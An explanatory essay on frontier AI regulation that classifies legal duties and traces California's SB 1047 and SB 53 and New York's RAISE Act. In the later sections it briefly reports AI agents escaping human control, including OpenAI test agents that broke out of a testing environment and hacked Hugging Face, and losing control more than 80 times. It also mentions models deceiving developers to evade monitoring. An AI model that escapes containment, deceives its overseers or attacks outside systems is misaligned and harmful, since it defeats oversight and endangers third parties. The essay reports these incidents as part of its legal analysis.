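# Disclosure duties and approval requirements in frontier AI law

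## Disclosure duties, approval requirements and the forms in between

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the largest general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first American state law aimed specifically at such models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York, Illinois and the European Union have their own rules.

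Duties in frontier AI laws differ in who decides whether a model is trained or released. An *information-forcing obligation* requires a developer to produce, publish or report information but leaves that decision to the developer. A *gating obligation* makes training or release unlawful until some condition is met or an authority has agreed.

A nutrition label is a disclosure duty. The food company must print the calories and fat content on the packet, but the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve the label before the food goes on sale. A new drug, however, needs approval before it can be sold. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application is in effect, and the application must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works. The FDA describes this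 premarket approval as a review by its own experts followed by the agency's agreement.

Disclosure duties and approval requirements have different effects when a company does the required work poorly. A biscuit maker with a sloppy label is already selling biscuits when the agency finds out, whereas a drug maker with sloppy trials cannot sell the drug because the agency has not approved it.

### Terms in the AI statutes

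SB 53 defines most of the vocabulary. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to reach the threshold. California counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and the California legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose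 catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. New York's RAISE Act covers a similar range of technologies and companies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), though only for models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

In California's SB 53, *deployment* means making a frontier model available to a third party to use, change, copy or build into other software. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, and neither does *internal use*, where the developer's own staff and systems run the model. Engineers use the word more broadly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "deploying" for internal use.

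A *system card* (or model card) is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. Developers published these cards before any statute required them to. Under SB 53, a developer can use a system card as its required transparency report if the card contains the information the law lists.

### Where "information-forcing" comes from

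The term *penalty default* began in contract theory, with a much stricter meaning than it has now. Contracts never cover everything, so courts fill the gaps with default rules. In "Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts" (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used the term for defaults that are deliberately unpleasant, rather than what most parties would have wanted. A party who dislikes such a default has to bargain for a different provision, and in doing so has to reveal what it knows.

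Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A miller sued a shipper for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court held that he could not recover them unless the shipper had known of the special circumstances. Without that rule, a miller who knew that a late delivery would ruin him could keep this from the shipper and pass on the whole risk at the ordinary price. Under the rule, he would lose the claim by staying silent, so he has a reason to tell the shipper.

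*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) applied the idea to public law. A *regulatory* penalty default is a harsh background rule that a company can escape by winning the agency's approval for an acceptable alternative. To get that approval, companies disclose what they already know. They also find out things that nobody yet knows, because the alternative has to rest on evidence.

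His leading case is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure. Businesses must give "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone they expose to listed carcinogens and reproductive toxins. The statute does not define such a warning, private citizens can sue, and penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A company that gave no warning has to prove that the exposure posed no significant risk. But a company owes no warning if the state agency has set a numerical exposure limit for the chemical and the company stays under it. Polluters therefore wanted the regulator to set limits and helped it with toxicity data, and California set nearly 300.

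It is less clear how much pollution this prevented. Karkkainen cites David Roe, who credited the measure with an 85 percent fall in airborne carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50 percent nationally. But Roe helped write Proposition 65, and federal reporting rules and ordinary emission standards also worked to reduce emissions in those years, so the 300 limits are better evidence for the mechanism.

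The Endangered Species Act shows that a harsh rule may fail to force out information until people believe it will be enforced. The Act bans harm to listed species, including harm through changes to their habitat, and since 1982 landowners have been able to get a permit by submitting a satisfactory conservation plan. For years hardly anyone applied, because plans were expensive, permits were uncertain, and enforcement was so patchy that it was cheaper to violate the ban quietly. That changed in the 1990s, when the possible listing of a small songbird, the California gnatcatcher, threatened to block building across much of southern California. By September 2001 landowners and officials had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres. Some landowners thought the negotiations looked like extortion, and Karkkainen grants that the line between the two is fine.

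Later writers used the term "information-forcing" more loosely. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, applies it to laws such as the Toxics Release Inventory, under which companies report the chemicals they release. These laws require disclosure directly, with no harsher rule that companies can avoid by disclosing.

Frontier AI laws like SB 53 are information-forcing mainly in the loose sense that they require disclosure. A developer that publishes a transparency report complies with the law, but doesn't avoid a harsher rule by doing so. Drug approval is a better example of the strict sense, because the ban on unapproved drugs makes companies run and report the trials. An approval requirement is therefore usually also a way to force companies to produce a great deal of information. It is an open question whether a disclosure duty produces good information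 without an approval requirement.

### Four forms, in rising order of constraint

The weakest form is a duty to *publish or report*. The developer writes a document and posts it on a website or sends it to an agency. This delays the launch only if the document takes longer to finish than the other preparations.

SB 53's reporting rule is a disclosure duty with a deadline, though it could be read literally as an approval requirement. A developer must publish its report before or at the same time as it deploys, so deploying without a report is unlawful. Nutrition labeling is a similar disclosure duty. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* (2009) section bans the sale of misbranded food, and National Agricultural Law Center's *Food Labeling* gives a non-compliant nutrition panel as an example of misbranding. In both cases, the developer or seller can meet the condition alone by producing the text,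 and nobody has to find the text adequate first.

A *self-applied bar* goes further. The law forbids releasing a model that is too risky, and the developer decides whether its own model is too risky. Food law has worked this way for more than a century. It bans the sale of adulterated food, and sellers judge whether theirs is adulterated. Drug law was once similar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned misbranded and adulterated drugs without requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs were safe. Under such a bar, a company that releases a dangerous product has broken the law even if its paperwork is perfect. The weakness is that the company judging the product is also the party with the most to gain from releasing it.

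The next form is *filing plus a waiting period*, in which the company files and then may not go ahead for a fixed time. Makers of dietary supplements, for example, must send the FDA a safety dossier 75 days before they market a product with a new ingredient. A successful filing earns a letter of "no objections", which is not an approval, as NutraIngredients' *FDA reiterates that 'FDA approved' is a bogus phrase in most cases* (2022) explains. The waiting period delays the company even when its filing is flawless, but it also gives the authority a chance to object before the company goes ahead.

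The strictest form is *prior approval*, where an activity is unlawful until an authority approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes this for frontier AI, modeled on the drug regulator, the nuclear regulator and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design and separately certifies its production.

This order ranks the forms by legal constraint, but the ranking can differ in practice. Labels on meat, poultry and egg products, for example, legally need approval from another federal agency, the Food Safety and Inspection Service. The agency "generically approves" most labels, however, so most producers get approval automatically. A 75-day wait that nobody can waive may therefore delay more products than this approval requirement does.

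### The power to stop a model

A *stop power* lets an authority or a court halt, restrict or withdraw a model, before or after release. A legislature can add one to any of the four forms, so it is separate from the scale above. For example, a statute might require only a report but still let a court order a model off the market. A statute might also require approval once, at launch, without giving the regulator any way to revoke it later.

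*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national governance capacity, likewise distinguishes approval, licensing or filing requirements from arrangements for suspension or withdrawal. Its single indicator for approval, licensing and filing is less helpful, because a country could satisfy it whether developers must wait for permission or can proceed after filing a form.

If the government does nothing, a gate holds the model back, but a stop power does not. A stop power takes effect only after an official has noticed a problem, decided that it is serious enough and issued an order that survives challenge. If the developer has already published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), withdrawing the model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

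### Five questions for any frontier AI law

Titles and preambles are a poor guide to which form a law takes. These questions do better:

1. What event triggers the duty? It may be the start of training, internal use, release or an accident.
2. What must the developer do before that event?
3. Who judges whether the developer did it well enough?
4. What happens if the authority is silent?
5. Who can stop the model?

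For release, these are the answers to the middle three questions under each of the four forms. The answer to the last question depends on whether the legislature added a stop power.

| Form | Before release | Who judges | If the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or report | The developer completes the document | Nobody beforehand; perhaps an enforcer later | Release goes ahead |
| Self-applied bar | The developer concludes that the risk is acceptable | The developer first; perhaps an enforcer later | Release goes ahead |
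| Filing plus waiting period | The developer files and the clock runs out | The authority, if it acts in time | Release goes ahead when the time is up |
| Prior approval | The authority agrees | The authority | Release stays unlawful |

The effect of a regulator's silence is easy to overlook, but it often determines whether a law works as an approval requirement. A statute might require approval but treat an application as approved if the regulator has not answered within 60 days. If the regulator is too overworked to answer any applications in time, they are all approved on day 61, and the approval requirement works as a waiting period.

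### Delaying a release and delaying development

Even a strict approval requirement may not affect the development of AI if it applies only to a model's release. If a regulator delays the release of a finished model for six months, the developer's staff can still use it during that time, including to help build the next one. Charnock and colleagues report that developers increasingly run highly capable models internally to automate AI research and development, with limited outside oversight.

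Delaying a release could still slow development indirectly, by cutting off the revenue that pays for the next training run. It could also speed up development by freeing computing power that would have gone to serving customers. Which effect is larger presumably varies by company.

SB 53 requires developers to report on each model when they deploy it. For internal use, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries inform the state about internal use without delaying it.

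Delaying development itself would take an approval requirement that applies earlier, before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how one could be introduced in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As risks rose, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases that nuclear plant operators submit. Eventually regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

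*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also proposes starting the work earlier. Developers would make the safety case for releasing a model before they began to develop it, though the approval requirement would still apply to release.

A regulator deciding whether to approve training has less evidence than one deciding whether to approve release, because there is no model to test yet. It has to judge a forecast of the model's capabilities, the company's security arrangements and a plan for later evaluations. However, requiring approval before training is the more direct way to slow capability progress.

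## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have applied before training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and exactly one year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Both bills deal with catastrophic harm from the largest models, but only SB 1047 would have banned some releases.

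### What SB 1047 would have required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with some costly modified versions of them. It was aimed at "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing, with limited human oversight, what would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity were also included.

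Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed reasonable cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer would also have had to make senior staff responsible for compliance with the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General.

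These duties went beyond disclosure, because the bill required a developer to build the security and the shutdown mechanism as well as describe them. A company with weak security might have had to postpone a training run until it fixed the problem. However, the developer itself would have decided whether its security was good enough, and it could have started training before any official read the protocol.

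SB 1047 would also have required the developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The same duties would have applied before the developer used the model for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that used a finished model to build its successor would apparently have had to test the finished model first, even if it never released that model. SB 53 does not count that kind of use as deployment.

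The strictest clause barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for those other purposes, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers would have applied this standard themselves, and the Attorney General might have learned of their judgment only later, because the first compliance statement was due up to 30 days after release.

SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General sue over any violation and ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In principle, a court could have blocked a release if the Attorney General had learned of the danger in time. Financial penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or theft, or imminently threatened public safety. They could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones,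 or up to $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million.

Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similar models. A developer as careful as its rivals would have had a decent defence, though the bill did not make the comparison conclusive.

### The certificate that disappeared

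An earlier version of SB 1047 came closer to requiring approval. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a third-party auditor before using or releasing a model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which analyzes the bill as it stood in June. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors.

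The bill would have required prior approval from a private firm instead of a public authority. Releasing a model without the auditor's certificate would have been unlawful, so an auditor who refused to sign, or took too long, would have blocked or delayed its release. The committee denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime", which is true in the sense that no official would have ruled on any model.

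By August, the bill no longer included the certificate. The version that passed required annual audits from 2026, but a developer could release a model without waiting for one. The grounds for an injunction, however, became broader. The June version would have let the Attorney General get a court order only in response to harm or an imminent threat, whereas the final text allowed an injunction for any violation.

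The March, June and August versions of the bill all gave a state body a role, but neither the June nor the August version had it approve individual models. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a state entity in the March version that would have overseen the development of frontier models. In the June version, the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General, accredited auditors and issued guidance. The August version had a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved regulations updating the compute thresholds.

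### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

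Newsom did not object to binding rules in principle. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, called for safety protocols and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought a California-only approach might be justified. He did not specifically criticize the ban on dangerous releases or the injunctions.

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked dangerous small models applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. His request for better evidence explains more about SB 53, because a state can gather evidence by making companies disclose it.

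### The case for transparency

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modeling, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The bill was meant to implement the group's recommendations.

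The committee presented the problem as a dilemma, quoting the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Safeguards imposed on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if lawmakers wait for stronger evidence, AI capabilities may advance rapidly before society is ready. A disclosure duty seems to avoid this dilemma, because it imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small and informs the government sooner if the danger is large.

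In the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature said that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public. It expected mandatory, standardized reports to give the government timely information, and transparency to improve accountability, competition and public trust.

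This is a good argument for collecting evidence, but it leaves open what happens once the evidence is collected. If a developer reported that its model could help someone design a pathogen, SB 53 would give the government no new power over the model. The legislature seems to have been aware of this gap, since it added in the findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

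The Working Group also recommended third-party assessments. The committee proposed requiring annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but SB 53 as enacted does not require audits.

The shutdown requirement also shrank. SB 1047 would have made developers build a shutdown capability, which critics called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The committee's 2025 amendments would have made developers disclose only whether they had one. The enacted law requires neither the capability nor the disclosure. In 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped human control, Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

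### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk*, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

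Under section 22757.12, a large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* on ten topics. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the law sets no minimum standard. The topic most directly related to release is how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but the developer determines the content of that review.

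A developer must publish a *transparency report* for each new or substantially modified frontier model it deploys. A smaller developer's report needs only basic product information: a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. Since the report may appear "concurrently with" deployment, a developer can post it when it launches the model, leaving outsiders no time to read it and object before the launch.

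The July 2025 version of the bill would also have required a developer whose deployment posed a catastrophic risk to explain why it was deploying the model anyway. The drafters evidently assumed that a company could lawfully release such a model if it gave its reasons. The final text dropped this requirement and did not add a ban on such releases.

The July version would also have made developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the final law, large developers have to send only summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

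Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 has no such clause, so the Attorney General must use other investigative powers, such as subpoenas, to get unredacted documents.

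Section 22757.13 requires a developer to report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for every incident.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the section gives it no power over the model concerned.

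Under section 22757.14, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions each year, and the legislature can adopt or ignore them. Under section 22757.15, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and go up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to count as a large frontier developer. The penalty clause applies only to these developers, even though smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

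These are the answers to the five questions for the bill that Newsom vetoed and the one that he signed:

| Question | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties? | Start of training, first use or release, an incident | Deployment, an incident, internal-use assessments; for the framework, being a large developer that has at least begun to train a frontier model |
| What must the developer do first? | Before training: security, shutdown capability and a protocol. Before release: tests and safeguards, and a judgment that the risk is not unreasonable | Publish the transparency report no later than deployment |
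| Who judges? | The developer first; auditors, the Attorney General and courts later | Nobody beforehand; the Attorney General and courts later |
| What if the authority is silent? | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| Who can stop the model? | A court, at the Attorney General's request | Nobody under SB 53 itself; perhaps a court under other law |

### Could a developer's own promise bind it?

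SB 53 may be stricter than it looks, because a large developer must "comply with" its framework as well as write and publish it, and can face a penalty if it does not. The committee's summary of the July 2025 version includes duties to write, implement and publish a framework, but not the words "comply with". Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model with certain hacking abilities until particular safeguards are in place. Releasing the model without them would then violate state law, so SB 53 would contain a bar on release that the developer writes and applies itself.

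In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the group said OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required at that level. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

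OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it needed the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release had become public by mid-November 2026.

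The dispute illustrates a weakness of the "comply with" duty, which holds developers to promises they write themselves. A developer can word a promise vaguely and later argue that it complied. It could also promise less, since SB 53 requires it to describe thresholds and safeguards but not to commit to withholding any model. Companies that make firm commitments therefore take on more legal risk than those that make loose ones.

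The developer can also change the promise. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires it to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. No one has to approve the justification. Read literally, this would let a company drop a promise, release the model the next day and publish the new framework four weeks after that.

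The Attorney General could reply that a company must comply with the framework on its website, so a change has no effect until the company publishes it. A secret change could also make the company's statements about its compliance misleading, which is a separate violation. But even if the Attorney General is right, the company can publish the change and release the model the same day. The remaining deterrent is embarrassment, because a company that deletes a safety promise just before a launch has to explain itself in public. Some companies might prefer to delay the launch.

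If a developer breaks its promise, section 22757.15 provides for a penalty but no order to withdraw the model, so a large developer could pay $1 million and keep selling it. The only injunctions in SB 53 are in its whistleblower provisions, which let an employee who assesses or manages safety risks ask a court for protection against retaliation.

### Injunctions under general California law

The Attorney General may be able to get an injunction another way. Section 5(c) of SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under existing law, which include California's unfair competition law. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows the Attorney General to seek injunctions against them. Courts generally treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, so the Attorney General could argue that releasing a model in breach of a framework is unlawful and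 ask a court to stop it. The developer would probably argue that the legislature chose a penalty as the only remedy for this breach. Section 5(c) weakens that argument, but the question appears to be untested.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, he sued OpenAI, seeking an injunction over the cyberattack.

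The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and a public-nuisance statute, but no section of SB 53. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew they were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. That allegation resembles a "comply with" claim under SB 53, but he uses it to argue that the company's public assurances about safety were misleading.

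The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

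The lawsuit concerns models that OpenAI was testing internally, a stage at which SB 53 does not require a transparency report. The unfair competition law applies to business practices in general, including training and testing. If a court ordered OpenAI to stop testing until it had better containment, the order could delay development as well as release. But the order would come only after an attack, and only if Bonta persuaded a judge.

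Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Many such incidents would probably not have to be reported under SB 53, because loss of control on its own counts only if someone dies or is injured. Some might qualify because the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The public cannot check whether OpenAI reported any of them to the Office of Emergency Services, because those reports are also exempt from the Public Records Act.

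## New York and Illinois: a deployment ban removed, an audit duty added

In June 2025, about nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the New York legislature passed a bill with a similar ban on dangerous releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace its text with a version of California's SB 53, which has no such ban. In 2026, Illinois also built on SB 53 and added a yearly audit by an outside firm.

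### The ban that New York passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. Section 1421 forbade them to deploy a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. SB 1047 had also covered both categories.

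Developers applied this ban to themselves, and no official had to review their judgment before a release. Before releasing a model, a developer did have to put appropriate safeguards in place, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. But the bill set no waiting period, so a company could have sent the copy and released the model on the same day.

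Like SB 1047, the bill covered some internal use. It defined deploying a model as using it or making it available to others, except to develop that model, to evaluate it or other frontier models, or to comply with the law. Using a finished model to help build its successor was apparently not exempt, so the ban could have delayed development as well as release.

### How the ban could have delayed a model

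The most direct way was through the courts. As under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction over any violation, but only after learning of the danger. The protocol would have been little help because it described the developer's testing procedure, not the results, which developers had to keep but did not have to send to anyone. The warning would probably have had to come from an employee or from trouble with an earlier model. A judge would then have had to decide whether the risk was "unreasonable," a term the bill did not define.

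Penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones might also have made a company hesitate. But the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, so the maximum for a first violation was less than a tenth of what they had spent. A company with billions in revenue might lose more from a month's delay than from the fine.

Lawsuits by victims could have cost developers much more. Private parties could not have sued under the RAISE Act, but it left other laws intact, so victims could still have sued for negligence and might have cited a breach of the ban as evidence. The developer's test records, which it had to keep while the model was deployed and for five years afterward, could have shown that it knew of the danger. If a company's tests had alarming results, its lawyers would have had good reason to recommend delaying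 deployment. The ban would have had much less effect on a company whose tests were too weak to find anything.

### What the amendment changed

The text Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, still contained the ban. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* records the June text as enacted that day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that she reportedly signed the original version, with lawmakers due to approve her changes in the new year.

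New York changed the bill through a chapter amendment, an arrangement in which the governor agrees to sign a bill if lawmakers then amend it as she asks. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's two main sponsors, introduced the amendment, S8828, in January 2026, and it had become law by mid-May. It repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one (New York State Senate, 2026).

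The legislature had dropped the outside audit requirement before the amendment. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill required a yearly independent audit, protected employees who reported dangers, and made new developers write a safety protocol before training their first large model. The bill that passed required only that developers review their own protocols once a year.

| | Earlier print | Passed in June 2025, signed in December | As amended in 2026 |
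|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million |
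| Injunction under the act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing with a state office before operating | No | No | Yes |

The amendment removed the deployment ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards, and the Attorney General's right to see a nearly unredacted protocol on request. It replaced them with SB 53's framework and transparency report, the regular summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

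The 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it now applies to fewer events. Under the 2025 text, the theft or escape of a model's weights counted as an incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and so did a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The amended law uses SB 53's much narrower definition.

New York's framework duty is slightly stricter than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. This could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous. New York's Attorney General could argue that an ambiguous framework is itself a violation because it lacks detail.

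The amended act has no injunction clause, but it preserves remedies under other laws. One such law, New York's Executive Law, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in business. A single release that breaches a framework might not count as repeated or persistent.

### Hochul's reasons and the negotiations

Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She described the agreed changes as clarifications, including standardized criteria for developers' frameworks.

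This criticism is reasonable, because the ban depends on an undefined word. But the amendment deleted the standard instead of making it more specific, and cutting the maximum penalties by 90 percent did not clarify anything. Berman and Oberfield attribute the governor's changes to aggressive lobbying by technology companies and other interested parties.

AI companies had been asking for a bill closer to SB 53, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports. Hochul's opening proposal was a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 nearly word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors would therefore have had to negotiate the deployment ban back in.

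After a stalemate, they won the 72-hour deadline, the more detailed frameworks and a new state office. They did not recover the ban, and they lost the test based on compute spending, which would have covered well-funded start-ups with little revenue and some Chinese developers. City & State reports that a requirement to give a warning in the safety plan replaced the ban. But the amended law has no separate duty to warn, and the closest equivalent is the summary of risk assessments in the transparency report.

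The sponsors had little leverage because the governor could veto the bill. The other main sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future, a pro-AI political committee, was running advertisements against him over the bill. On December 11, eight days before the signing, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026). Bores still regarded the result as progress because it went beyond SB 53.

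### Could the new office add a waiting period?

The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will carry it out.

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the office and has paid its share of the office's costs. The office does not have to approve the statement, which need only identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people. A company with a model already running in the state must file by January 1. Because the section covers development, it also applies before training. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

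Under section 1429, the office can also adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as requiring companies to provide more information after an incident or send their frameworks to the office. The section sets no deadline for any of these rules, and companies must comply with the law whether or not the office has made them.

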